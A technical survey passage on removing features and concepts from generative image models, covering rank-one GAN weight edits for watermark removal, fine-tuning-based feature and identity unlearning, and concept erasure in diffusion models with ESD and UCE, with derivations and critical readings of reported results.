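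The formula also shows why $d$ should be $C^{-1}k_*$ rather than $k_*$. Suppose the marked watermark lies across a patch of sky. Its key is then mostly sky with a little text, so an edit along $k_*$ would change the sky in every picture. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the sky component, because sky is common and $C$ is therefore large in that direction. The rarer text then makes up a larger share of $d$.

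### From marked regions to one direction

To remove text, a person brushes over it in several generated images. Each marked region covers several cells of the layer's grid, and each cell supplies a key, so ten images can easily yield more than a hundred keys. Bau and colleagues could give every key its own direction, but an edit that can use more directions can disturb more of the layer. With $S$ directions as the columns of a matrix $D_S$, the edit becomes $W_0 + \Lambda_S D_S^T$, which has rank $S$.

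They therefore look for the single direction that best captures what sets the marked keys apart from ordinary ones. They first whiten the keys, replacing each $k$ with $k' = C^{-1/2}k$. After this step, ordinary keys vary equally in every direction, so a direction in which the marked keys are unusually large reflects something specific to the marked regions. With the whitened keys as the columns of $K'$, they take the eigenvector $q$ of $K'K'^T$ with the largest eigenvalue and convert it back:

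$$d = C^{-1/2}q.$$

With only one marked key, this again gives $C^{-1}k_*$, though its length may differ. A rank-$S$ edit uses the top $S$ eigenvectors.

Bau and colleagues justify this as a form of compression. If ordinary keys follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $C$, one can design an efficient code for them. The marked keys are unusual, so they need longer messages in that code, and the leading eigenvectors are the directions that add most to the message length.

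Marking several images helped most in an experiment that replaced church domes with trees. The edit turned 48.7 percent of dome pixels into trees when its direction came from several images, compared with 39.7 percent when it came from one.

We can also use the same criterion to select individual units. If we ignore correlations between units and consider only single-unit directions, the best choices are the units whose average squared activation in the marked regions is highest relative to their usual variance. Bau and colleagues used this score to choose which watermark units to zero, so the two methods they compared differ mainly in whether they can combine units and account for correlations between them.

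### Nonlinear layers

Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix. They also add biases, normalise, rescale channels according to the latent code, and apply an activation function. There is then no formula for $\Lambda$, so Bau and colleagues keep the direction $d$ and search for the best $\Lambda$ by gradient descent:

$$\Lambda_1 = \arg\min_\Lambda \|v_* - f(k_*;\, W_0 + \Lambda d^T)\|,$$

where $f$ is the whole layer. In their example layer, $\Lambda$ has 2,304 numbers, whereas the weight matrix has about 1.2 million. The edit is narrow because it has few degrees of freedom, even though it may slightly change nearly every weight in the layer.

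They tried the search in two ways. One optimises $\Lambda$ directly. The other, projected gradient descent, updates all the layer's weights and, every ten steps, discards the part of the change outside the permitted directions. They ran it for 2,001 steps.

The table compares both with unconstrained edits on two tasks in the church generator, replacing domes with spires and replacing domes with trees. The efficacy columns give the share of dome pixels that changed as intended in 10,000 images. The LPIPS columns give the unintended change outside the domes.

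| Edit | Spires: efficacy | Spires: LPIPS | Trees: efficacy | Trees: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, projected gradient descent | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| Constrained, $\Lambda$ optimised directly | 80.0% | 0.10 | 59.4% | 0.13 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| All weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

Constraining the direction considerably reduced side effects in both tasks. It also made the edits more effective, as one would expect if the unconstrained edits were adapting to the look of their example. In a third task, adding smiles to faces, the constrained edit was less effective. It raised the share of smiling faces from 78.4 to 84.4 percent, while the unconstrained one-layer edit raised it to 90.9 percent. But the unconstrained edit changed the rest of the face far more, with an LPIPS of 0.30 against 0.04. In side-by-side comparisons,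 crowd workers found the unconstrained edit's images more realistic only 6.8 percent of the time.

This comparison is weaker because the unconstrained edits, as Bau and colleagues describe them, minimised only the mismatch with the example. Adding the term that protects other images might have reduced the damage. Bau and colleagues also didn't test an edit along $k_*$ itself. The results therefore support constraining the direction, but they don't isolate the benefit of using $C$ to choose it. The spires edit also had rank ten, while the trees edit had rank one.

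### Which layers suit editing

The method assumes that the key at one location largely determines what the generator draws there. This assumption fails in some layers, where an object depends on the combined activity of neighbouring locations. Bau and colleagues tested this by keeping a small patch of a layer's activations, setting the rest to zero, and generating the image. They used FID to compare the rendered patches with crops of the same size from complete images. A low FID means the patches look much the same with or without their surroundings.

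By this test, the best feature maps for editing in StyleGANv2 are 6 to 11, the outputs of convolutional layers 5 to 10. In Progressive GANs, layers 4 and above are suitable. The dome edits changed convolutional layer 7 of the church generator, and the smile edits changed layer 9 of the face generator.

Another way to choose a layer is to try them all. Bau and colleagues did this with a Progressive GAN that generates images of kitchens, in which bright windows cause reflections on shiny tabletops. They wanted to invert this relationship, so that adding a window would dim the reflections. They optimised a rank-one change at each layer and kept the one with the lowest loss. That change, in layer 6, reversed the effect, so a rank-one edit can evidently alter a relationship between distant parts of an image as well as the appearance of one object.

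### The watermark experiment

To remove watermarks, Bau and colleagues marked the text in the middle and along the bottom of ten images from the church generator. They used these marks to rank units by their association with text, and zeroed the top 30 or the top 60. *Rewriting Generative Networks* (Bau, 2020) shows that the 30 units were in layer 5. Bau and colleagues also used the marks to compute a single direction $d$ for a rank-one update.

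The update also needed a target, an example of what the layer should output where there had been text. The researchers used one image in which zeroing 30 units had removed the watermark. They then counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images from each version of the model.

| Version of the model | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks along the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units zeroed | 0 | 6 |
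| 60 units zeroed | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one update | 0 | 0 |

Only the rank-one update removed all the text. Bau and colleagues report that it made few changes to the main content, unlike zeroing 60 units. They support this with example images but give no LPIPS score for the rank-one edit.

The difference between zero and a handful of remaining watermarks could be due to chance. If two edits had the same true rate, a split of six to zero would occur about 3 percent of the time and a split of four to zero about 12 percent. The main advantage of the rank-one edit over zeroing 60 units is therefore its cleaner pictures. Finding zero watermarks in 1,000 images also doesn't rule out a low rate. The counts may not hold for unusual images, because Bau and colleagues ran StyleGANv2 with truncation set to 0.5, which moves the vector computed from each latent code halfway toward the average and so produces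 more typical images.

Zeroing 30 units amounts to a rank-30 change in the next layer's weights. Bau and colleagues expected the rank-one update to loosely approximate this larger edit, because they had fitted it to an image cleaned by zeroing units. Surprisingly, it removed text that the larger edit had missed.

The likely explanation is that the cleaned image and the ten marked images play different roles. The cleaned image supplies the target value, meaning the layer's desired output once the text is gone. The ten marked images determine the direction, and so where the correction applies. Some text along the bottom survives zeroing, probably because units outside the chosen 30 contribute to it. But Bau and colleagues picked an image in which zeroing had worked, so those failures did not affect the update. The update's direction can also use every unit in the key, including many that only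 weakly indicate text.

The rank-one constraint also limits unintended changes. Zeroing 30 units to clean an image also removes whatever else they contributed, such as some texture in a wall, and a more flexible edit could learn to reproduce that loss. The rank-one update can change the output only in proportion to $d^Tk$, so it has little effect on walls whose keys don't resemble those of text.

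We can't confirm this explanation from one experiment with one set of marks. We could test it further by repeating the edit with different sets of ten images, and with a target from an image that zeroing had only partly cleaned. If the explanation is right, the partly cleaned target should leave similar remnants in other images.

Some support comes from image classifiers. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) applied the same kind of update to a version of CLIP that classified household objects as iPods when a paper reading "iPod" was attached to them. They edited one layer so that the text produced the same response as a blank patch. One version of the edit used only a photograph of a labelled teapot, and another used only a picture of a can opener with the word pasted on. Each version corrected all the errors in their test.

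Fine-tuning several layers on the same example also corrected many of the errors, but less reliably, and the model began to associate the text "iPod" with the class of the training example or became worse at recognising real iPods. This fits the idea that a more flexible edit learns incidental features of its example. However, fine-tuning also used a class label, while the rank-one edit used none, so the rank-one constraint may not be the only reason for the difference.

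Santurkar and colleagues found the same pattern with snow. They used one altered picture of a police van to edit a different classifier so that it treated snowy road as ordinary road. The classifier became better at recognising several other kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on that picture did not help. The edited classifier did slightly worse on 246 test images that contained snow, getting three more wrong than before.

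### Earrings, windows, trees and glasses

Bau and colleagues also removed several ordinary objects with a copy-and-paste interface. To remove the main window from churches, the user copies a piece of blank wall, which supplies the target value, pastes it over a window in one image, and then marks windows in a few other images to set the direction. This method always replaces the object it removes, because the layer has to output something where the window was.

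A rank-one edit replaced the central windows with a blank wall, or sometimes with a wall that had different details. Another removed many types of earrings from heads in different poses, although the user had erased only one pair.

Removing trees required a rank-ten edit. The edit removed trees in front of churches and exposed the buildings behind them, but the model could still draw trees beside a building. This shows that a generator can stop drawing an object in one context and still draw it in another. The result is precise for someone who only wants an unobstructed view, but a failure for someone who wants a generator without trees.

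Bau and colleagues illustrate each of these edits with twelve pairs of images and give no counts. They chose the twelve that scored highest along the edit's direction out of 1,000 random images. The edit acts strongly on these images, so they are useful for finding damage but poor for finding features the edit missed. If an unusual earring produced a key that the direction failed to pick up, its image would score low and probably not appear.

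Editing removed the glasses less cleanly than the other features. A rank-three edit removed most of them from the face generator's images and restored most of the face underneath. But some faces kept the arms of the glasses, and the refraction of the lenses also remained.

These remnants are visible traces. Lenses distort how the skin and eyes behind them look, and the edited model still drew some of that distortion after the glasses were gone. So the network was still computing something specific to faces with glasses. A classifier that detects frames and lenses might count such an image as a successful removal.

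The edit may have missed the remnants because they have different keys. The side pieces lie next to hair and ears, away from the lenses, and the refraction appears in the cheeks and around the eyes. Three directions might not cover all of these. Another layer may also draw the refraction, and then no edit to this layer would remove it completely. An editor could test these explanations by also marking the side pieces and the distorted skin, and raising the rank. If the refraction remained however many directions the edit included, another layer would be the more likely source.

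### What stays in the weights

The watermark edit left no visible remnants in the 1,000 images, but it changes only one layer, so some of the computation that produced watermarks is still there. For any latent code, the layers before the edited one compute the same keys as in the original model, including the keys that used to produce text. Someone who knew $d$ could compute $d^Tk$ at each location and map where the watermark would probably have been. The later layers are also unchanged, so they would presumably still draw letters if they received the old value.

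In the linear case, the edited layer's weights alone don't determine its original response to the watermark key, because adding any multiple of $d^T$ to any row of $W_1$ gives another possible set of original weights. Recovering that response would require the original model or a further assumption about the original weights.

Research on language models suggests that such an assumption can be enough. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* anticipated edits to other kinds of network, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) used the same least-squares derivation to insert many facts into a language model at once. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues tried to undo rank-one edits that had each changed one fact, without access to the original weights or any information about the edit.

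They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size:

$$W_1 = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

An edit has to be strong to override what the model had learned, so it should be among the largest pieces. In GPT2-XL, the largest piece was nearly parallel to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Deleting the 11 largest pieces restored the original answer for 94.5 percent of 310 edits and left the edited answer in place for 1.3 percent.

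Newer models were harder to restore. The best results were 80 percent for Llama 3 and 63 percent for Qwen2.5, where the largest pieces resembled the edit less closely. In both models, the method removed the new answer more often than it recovered the old one. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) presents a method that reverses chosen edits and keeps others. In models with 100 edited facts, it could reverse a single edit or 50 at once.

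Youssef and colleagues' technique might not work on the church generator. It relies on the edit making a new answer unusually prominent in the weights, whereas the watermark edit replaces text with plain background and may not stand out in that way. Someone with the original model does not need the technique, because subtracting the original weights from the edited ones gives $\Lambda d^T$ exactly, and removing that term brings the watermarks back.

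## Fine-tuning a GAN to imitate its own feature-free images

The rank-one edit changed only one layer, which may be why it left behind the arms of the glasses and the refraction from their lenses. Fine-tuning all the weights changes every layer, but it needs more training images than a handful of retouched ones. In *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, Moon, Cho and Kim (2024) use the original generator to produce the corrected images. For a latent code that gives a face with glasses, they compute a nearby code that gives roughly the same face without them. They then train the edited model to produce the face without glasses from the original code.

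### A direction for the feature

The user looks through generated images and selects those that contain the target feature. Nobody has to outline the feature or find matching pairs of images. The method averages the latent codes of the selected images, averages the codes of the rest, and takes the difference:

$$z_e = \bar{z}_{\text{with}} - \bar{z}_{\text{without}}.$$

If the two groups differ on average only in the feature, $z_e$ points toward it. Scaling $z_e$ to length 1 gives $u$, and the projection $u^Tz$ measures how far a code $z$ lies in that direction. Moon and colleagues assume that an image contains the feature if its code's projection reaches a threshold $t$, which they set to the average projection of the selected and unselected images.

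StyleGAN's first few layers, the mapping network, turn the random numbers into a second vector that controls the image. Moon and colleagues find the unwanted feature's direction among these second vectors and fine-tune only the layers after the mapping network.

The projection is a fairly good but imprecise test for the feature. In a Progressive GAN trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a random image with bangs has a larger projection than a random image without them 89 percent of the time. For beards, the figure is 81 percent.

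### Two losses

Let $f$ be the original generator, whose weights stay fixed, and $g_\theta$ the edited one, which starts as a copy. Let $s(z)$ be 1 if $u^Tz \ge t$ and 0 otherwise. Where the feature is absent, the edited model should copy the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = (1 - s(z))\,\|g_\theta(z) - f(z)\|_1.$$

Where the feature is present, it should copy what the original produces from a shifted code:

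$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = s(z)\,\|g_\theta(z) - f\big(z - (u^Tz - t)\,u\big)\|_1.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute pixel differences. The shift reduces the code's component along $u$ to the threshold $t$ and leaves the rest of the code unchanged. For example, if $u = (1, 0)$ and $t = 0.5$, the code $(2, 1)$ becomes $(0.5, 1)$. Pixel losses tend to blur images, so Moon and colleagues add a third term that compares brightness, contrast and structure.

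A weight $\alpha$ sets how much removal counts relative to copying. The original Progressive GAN produced bangs in 6.74 percent of images and had an FID of 48.05. At the lowest of five values of $\alpha$, the edited model produced them in 5.36 percent of images and had an FID of 48.41. At the highest, the rate fell to 0.01 percent and the FID rose to 50.57.

Errors in the projection test affect both losses. When the test misses a face with bangs, the copying loss trains the edited model to keep the bangs. When it wrongly flags a face without bangs, the removal loss alters an image that should have stayed the same.

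Nothing in these losses requires the generator to lose the ability to draw the feature. They both reach zero if

$$g_\theta(z) = f\big(z - \max(0,\, u^Tz - t)\,u\big).$$

A model could imitate the feature-free images by capping one coordinate of the latent code and then running the original layers unchanged, which would leave everything that draws glasses intact. Fine-tuning may not arrive at that solution, but the losses don't penalise it. A low rate of the target feature is therefore evidence only that the feature is absent from samples, and Moon and colleagues brought back some bangs by searching for latent codes that produced them.

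### Results in StyleGAN

Moon and colleagues removed four features from a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs. A classifier, instead of a user, sorted 5,000 generated images. It then measured how often the target feature appeared in 10,000 images from each model.

| Feature | Target rate, original | Target rate, edited | FID, original | FID, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
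| Bangs | 4.48% | 0.26% | 20.97 | 25.88 |
| Beard | 21.96% | 1.37% | 20.93 | 25.12 |
| Hat | 2.10% | 0.12% | 21.00 | 24.75 |
| Glasses | 6.16% | 0.19% | 20.86 | 23.86 |

The target rate fell by about 94 to 97 percent in each case, after roughly ten minutes of fine-tuning on four graphics cards. FID rose by 3 to 5 points. Some rise is expected, because the comparison photographs still include the feature. But removing hats raised FID by 3.75, almost as much as removing beards, even though only about 2 percent of the original model's images had hats and ten times as many had beards. Losing so few hats should hardly affect FID, so the edit probably changed many faces that never had the feature.

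Moon and colleagues also recruited 13 people from a graduate school for machine learning and artificial intelligence. Each person spent about five minutes marking glasses in 500 generated images, then judged a model edited using those marks. They saw no overall loss of quality. In 50 comparisons per person, they preferred the original model's image and the edited model's image equally often, 15.2 times each on average, and otherwise found the two similar.

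The participants also counted glasses in 500 images drawn at random from the two models. On average, they found glasses in 47.9 images from the original model and 3.2 from the edited one. If each model supplied about half the images, the rates were 19 percent and 1.3 percent, far higher than the classifier's 6.16 and 0.19 percent. By both measures, most glasses disappeared, but the classifier seems to miss many, so the very low rates in the table are probably underestimates.

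### Comparison with a reference model

For the Progressive GAN, Moon and colleagues also trained a reference model only on photographs without the feature. Bangs appeared in 0.49 percent of the reference model's images and 0.42 percent of the edited model's. For beards, the rates were 0.98 percent and 1.01 percent. In samples of 10,000 images, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The edited model had a slightly better FID than the reference model when the feature removed was bangs, 49.82 against 51.37.

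It is unclear how independent the reference model was of the original. The main text describes it as trained from scratch, but according to the appendix, it started from the trained original and was trained for another 96,000 iterations without the excluded photographs. If the appendix is right, the reference model had already learned to generate bangs and might have kept traces of them.

The edited model did not match the reference model when Moon and colleagues applied the method to a variational autoencoder (VAE), another type of generator that starts from a latent code. Beards appeared in 2.41 percent of the edited VAE's images, more than twice the reference model's 1.09 percent.

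### Glasses and age

Each of the 13 participants also compared ten pairs of images generated from the same codes by the original and edited models. In 45 percent of pairs, they judged that nothing except the target had changed. In 43 percent they saw changes to one or two other features, and in 12 percent they saw changes to more than two. Because the pairs were random, many of the faces probably had no glasses before the edit. If so, many of these changes affected faces that the edit should have left unchanged.

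Moon and colleagues trace the problem to age. In FFHQ, people with glasses are more likely to be elderly, so the two groups of latent codes differ in age as well as in glasses. Suppose that 60 percent of the faces with glasses are old and 30 percent of the others are. If glasses shift a code by $a$ and old age shifts it by $b$, then

$$z_e = a + (0.6 - 0.3)\,b.$$

Moving a code against this direction removes the glasses and also makes the person look younger. Attributes that vary together like this are called entangled. An editor could reduce the effect by choosing comparison images with the same mix of ages, which would make the second term zero. Moon and colleagues suggested using algorithms that separate entangled features but did not test any.

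Entanglement also affects other methods. *UNO* (2025) describes removing the attribute "male" from a small VAE trained on CelebA. The edited model turned male faces into female ones, but it also gave them broader smiles and put more eye make-up on women. When the target was men with dark hair, the model changed the men into women and kept the hair colour. Changing the hair colour instead would also have met the request, so with a combined target, the training process determines which attribute changes.

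### Moving away from a model of the feature

In *Adapt then Unlearn*, Tiwary, Guha and colleagues (2023) look for a direction in the generator's weights instead of its latent codes. They again start with generated images that a user, or a classifier standing in for one, has sorted by whether they contain the feature. They fine-tune a copy of the generator on the images with the feature until nearly all its images contain it. If the copy's weights are $\theta_N$ and the original weights are $\theta_G$, the difference $\theta_G - \theta_N$ points away from the feature.

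Simply moving the weights further in that direction, which Tiwary and colleagues call extrapolation, suppresses the feature but degrades the images. They therefore go back to the original generator and resume GAN training on the images without the feature, while adding a penalty for being close to the copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{repulsion}} = \exp\!\left(-\alpha\,\|\theta - \theta_N\|^2\right).$$

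The table shows their results for a StyleGAN2 trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA. "Reduction" is the percentage fall in the number of images with the feature. Tiwary and colleagues trained the reference models from scratch. The original model's FID was 5.3.

| Feature | Reduction, edited | Reduction, reference | FID, edited | FID, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 90.5% | 84.5% | 11.16 | 7.58 |
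| Hats | 94.4% | 98.7% | 9.45 | 6.35 |
| Baldness | 94.0% | 72.1% | 11.07 | 7.18 |
| Eyeglasses | 93.6% | 58.6% | 9.66 | 6.50 |

For three of the four features, the edited model produced the feature less often than the reference model did. The eyeglasses result is especially odd because the reference model still produced 41 percent as many images with glasses as the original. Classifier errors don't easily explain this, since the same classifier found far fewer glasses in the edited model's images. Perhaps some training photographs with glasses were mislabeled and stayed in the data. In any case, going below the reference rate doesn't bring a model closer to one that never learned the feature.

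Bangs are more common on women, so removing them could reduce the number of women in the images. Tiwary and colleagues checked this with 15,000 images from each model. Extrapolation increased the number of male faces, but their two-stage method changed it only slightly. This is probably because the images without bangs still include many women, and GAN training on those images penalizes the generator if it stops producing women.

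The experiments support the penalty better than the theory does. Tiwary and colleagues show that the divergence between two models' images cannot exceed the divergence between their weights. This doesn't guarantee that the images will differ, so a generator could move far from $\theta_N$ and still produce images with the feature. In the experiments, adding the penalty raised the reduction for hats from 84.7 to 94.4 percent, with almost no change in FID.

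### Training against unwanted images

A GAN's discriminator can also be used to remove a feature. In *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) continue training with the unwanted images labelled as fakes, so that the generator learns to avoid them. They call this data redaction, as distinct from deleting data and retraining. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the original generator drew airplanes about 13 percent of the time. Redaction cut this to about 1 percent, while a model retrained without airplanes and similar pictures still drew airplanes 6.2 percent of the time. Redaction can also remove artifacts that appear in no training image, such as stray white pixels along the border, which can't be removed by deleting data.

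Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Discriminator-Guided Unlearning* (2025), applied a related idea to GANs that generate images of a requested class. They penalised the generator whenever its images of the target class looked real to the discriminator, and it then produced noise when asked for that class. For cats in CIFAR-10, the FID between generated and real cats was 421, compared with 126 for a model retrained without cats. Lee and colleagues treat a higher FID as better forgetting, but the retrained model did not produce such noise, so the noise makes the two models easy to tell apart.

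### Removing a particular person

Recent work on GANs has applied the imitation method to individual people's faces. *Generative Adversarial Networks Unlearning* (2023) had already proposed finding the latent code of an unwanted image and training the generator to produce a substitute from it. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity*, introduced a method called GUIDE that removes a person using a single photograph. An encoder converts the photograph into a code $w_u$, and the generator learns to respond to it as the original responds to

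$$w_t = \bar{w} - d\,\frac{w_u - \bar{w}}{\|w_u - \bar{w}\|},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average code. The substitute lies a distance $d$ beyond the average face, on the opposite side from the person. Training also covers codes near $w_u$, because other photographs of the same person will have slightly different codes.

The side effects grow with the number of people removed. In *SUGAR*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a face-recognition network to score the similarity of retained faces before and after each edit, where 1 means identical. After GUIDE had removed 50 people from the FFHQ collection, the average score was 0.01, so the other people had become unrecognisable too. *SUGAR*, which learns a separate substitute for each removed person and limits changes to weights that matter for nearby faces, scored 0.36. In a user study, 60 participants correctly matched retained faces 86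 percent of the time after *SUGAR* and 1.9 percent after GUIDE. Most participants could not match the removed faces after either edit.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that GUIDE's substitutes formed a distinct cluster in the generator's internal features. Someone inspecting the model might therefore work out whose face had been removed, even if they could not recover the face.

*LEGATO* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses GUIDE's substitutes but freezes the original weights and trains small added networks, called adapters. When one person was removed from FFHQ, the FID between the edited and original models' images was 6.12, compared with 7.77 for GUIDE, and LEGATO trained 95 percent fewer parameters. But the file still contains the complete original generator, so anyone who can take out the adapters can recover the removed face.

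## Editing how a diffusion model responds to the concept's name

The church generator adds watermarks that no one requested, but a text-to-image model usually draws a church because the prompt contains the word "church". An editor can therefore also remove an object by changing how the model responds to the object's name. Two methods from 2023, ESD and UCE, do this. ESD retrains the model to steer away from the concept, and UCE calculates new weights directly. Most later methods extend one of them or use them as a baseline.

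### Training the model to steer away

Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs only the concept's name, $c$, and no pictures. The goal is a model that produces an image $x$ less often the more strongly the original model associates that image with $c$:

$$P(x) \propto \frac{P_0(x)}{P_0(c \mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

Here $P_0$ is the original model's distribution and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. By Bayes' rule, $P_0(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $P_0(x \mid c)/P_0(x)$. Substituting this and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

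$$\nabla \log P(x) = \nabla \log P_0(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log P_0(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_0(x)].$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to scale, the negative of such a gradient for a noisy image, so the same combination works for predictions. The edited model should respond to the name with

$$\epsilon_{\text{edited}} = \epsilon_{\text{none}} - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{text}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}}],$$

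where both predictions on the right come from the original model.

The bracket is the one in the guidance formula, and ESD reverses its sign. Suppose the edited model reproduces this target exactly and its prediction without a prompt stays the same. Guidance then multiplies the reversed bracket by $\alpha$:

$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon_{\text{none}} - \alpha\eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{text}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}}].$$

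With $\alpha = 7.5$ and $\eta = 1$, the word "church" pushes the image away from churches as strongly as it used to pull it toward them.

In each training step, the model being edited generates a partly denoised image from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once without it. The two predictions are combined into a target, and training adjusts the edited model's weights to bring its own prediction closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 steps with one image each.

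This loss doesn't penalise the network for keeping its knowledge of what a church looks like. In fact, a network that met the target exactly would have to compute the church-specific part of the prediction in order to subtract it, though a real model may only approximate this after 1,000 steps.

### Which layers to train

The effect of ESD depends on which weights it trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. ESD-u freezes those layers and trains the rest of the U-Net.

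When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, aspects of it also disappeared from images in other artists' styles. ESD-x removed the style mainly when the prompt named Van Gogh, so they recommend it for erasing artists' styles. In a user study, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image came from the same artist as five real works. Imitations from the unedited Stable Diffusion scored 3.21, slightly more than real works by similar artists, and images from the ESD-x models scored 1.12.

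The wider effect of ESD-u is an advantage for removing nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention nudity. ESD-u cut the number of test images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

Raising $\eta$ removes more of the concept but also does more damage to other images. With $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83 percent of nudity, and a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7 percent. With $\eta = 3$ the figures were 88 and 14 percent, and with $\eta = 10$ they were 92 and 34 percent. Going from $\eta = 1$ to $\eta = 10$ therefore removed nine more percentage points of nudity, but the added loss of accuracy was about four times the loss at $\eta = 1$.

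### Solving for the new weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE; Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula instead of training to edit the weights. UCE changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$, the two matrices through which the prompt enters cross-attention.

The editor chooses an anchor for each name to be erased. An artist's name might get the anchor "art", and "nudity" gets the empty prompt. The edited matrix should return for the erased name what the original returned for the anchor. The editor also lists concepts whose outputs should stay the same. Write $W_0$ for the original matrix, $c_i$ for the embedding of an erased name, $c_i^*$ for its anchor and $c_j$ for a preserved concept. Then $v_i^* = W_0c_i^*$ is the desired output, and UCE minimises

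$$\sum_{i} \|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j} \|Wc_j - W_0c_j\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W = \Big(\sum_i v_i^* c_i^T + W_0 C_0\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^T + C_0\Big)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \sum_j c_j c_j^T.$$

The inverse exists only if the erased and preserved embeddings together cover every direction of the embedding space. A short list of embeddings doesn't, so Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues also preserve each coordinate direction. This adds a multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, to $C_0$ and discourages large changes in any direction. The text encoder splits words into pieces called tokens, and if a name spans several, the method aligns its last token with the anchor's last token. An edit takes less than a minute.

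Both papers removed ten object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They generated 500 images of each class and measured how often a standard classifier recognised it. The table shows these percentages for four classes, along with the average over all ten. "Others" means the nine classes that should remain.

| Class removed | Target, original | Target, ESD-u | Target, UCE | Others, original | Others, ESD-u | Others, UCE |
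|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 8.4 | 78.7 | 71.6 | 80.2 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 77.4 | 51.5 | 78.7 |
| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 1.4 | 76.0 | 65.4 | 77.4 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 49.4 | 77.0 |
| Average of ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 79.8 |

UCE removed more than ESD-u without measurably harming the other classes, even though the editors gave it no list of objects to preserve. ESD-u sometimes removed only an object's most distinctive parts, such as the crosses on a church or the ribs of a parachute.

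However, this test favors UCE, because ESD's test prompts had the form "an image of a church" and UCE changes how the model responds to the word "church". UCE did worse than ESD-u on the nudity prompts, which often don't name the concept. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues found that UCE reduced nudity by 49 percent and ESD-u by 64 percent. The 64 percent is lower than the 83 percent reported in the ESD paper, so the size of these reductions depends on the experiment. The object results therefore show that UCE is good at disconnecting a name, but they are weak evidence about whether the model can still draw a church.

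UCE can also erase many names at once. One test used 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. With 100 artists erased, FID on ordinary captions was 15.09, close to the original 14.49, and the CLIP score fell only from 31.32 to 30.08. With 500 erased, FID rose to 72.40 and the CLIP score fell to 21.06. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general ability to generate images.

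Another explanation is algebraic. An embedding in this model has 768 numbers, so a matrix can't satisfy a thousand unrelated constraints exactly, and the errors grow as more of those constraints require a change. Erasing 500 randomly chosen object names instead of artists would help distinguish the two explanations. Noise also accumulates when an editor applies closed-form updates one after another, according to *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026).

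### The same rank-one update

With one erased name and one anchor, UCE makes almost the same change as the edit that removed watermarks from the church generator. Let $C_0$ include the term $\lambda I$, and write the edited matrix as $W_0 + \Delta$. The objective becomes

$$\|\Delta c - r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^T), \qquad r = v_* - W_0c,$$

where $r$ is the change that the editor wants in the output for $c$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta(C_0 + cc^T) = rc^T$, so

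$$\Delta = r\,c^T(C_0 + cc^T)^{-1}.$$

To simplify this, let $d = C_0^{-1}c$. Multiplying $d$ by $C_0 + cc^T$ gives $c\,(1 + d^Tc)$, which means that $(C_0 + cc^T)^{-1}c = d/(1 + d^Tc)$. Therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - W_0c)\,d^T}{1 + d^Tc}.$$

This is a column vector times a row vector, so the change has rank one. In the GAN, the corresponding formula for a linear layer was

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - W_0k_*)\,d^T}{d^Tk_*}, \qquad d = C^{-1}k_*.$$

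The concept's embedding $c$ takes the place of the watermark's key $k_*$. The only other difference in form is the 1 in the denominator. It appears because the GAN edit requires the new output exactly, whereas UCE weighs it against the preservation terms. UCE moves the output for $c$ only a fraction of the way to the anchor:

$$\frac{d^Tc}{1 + d^Tc}.$$

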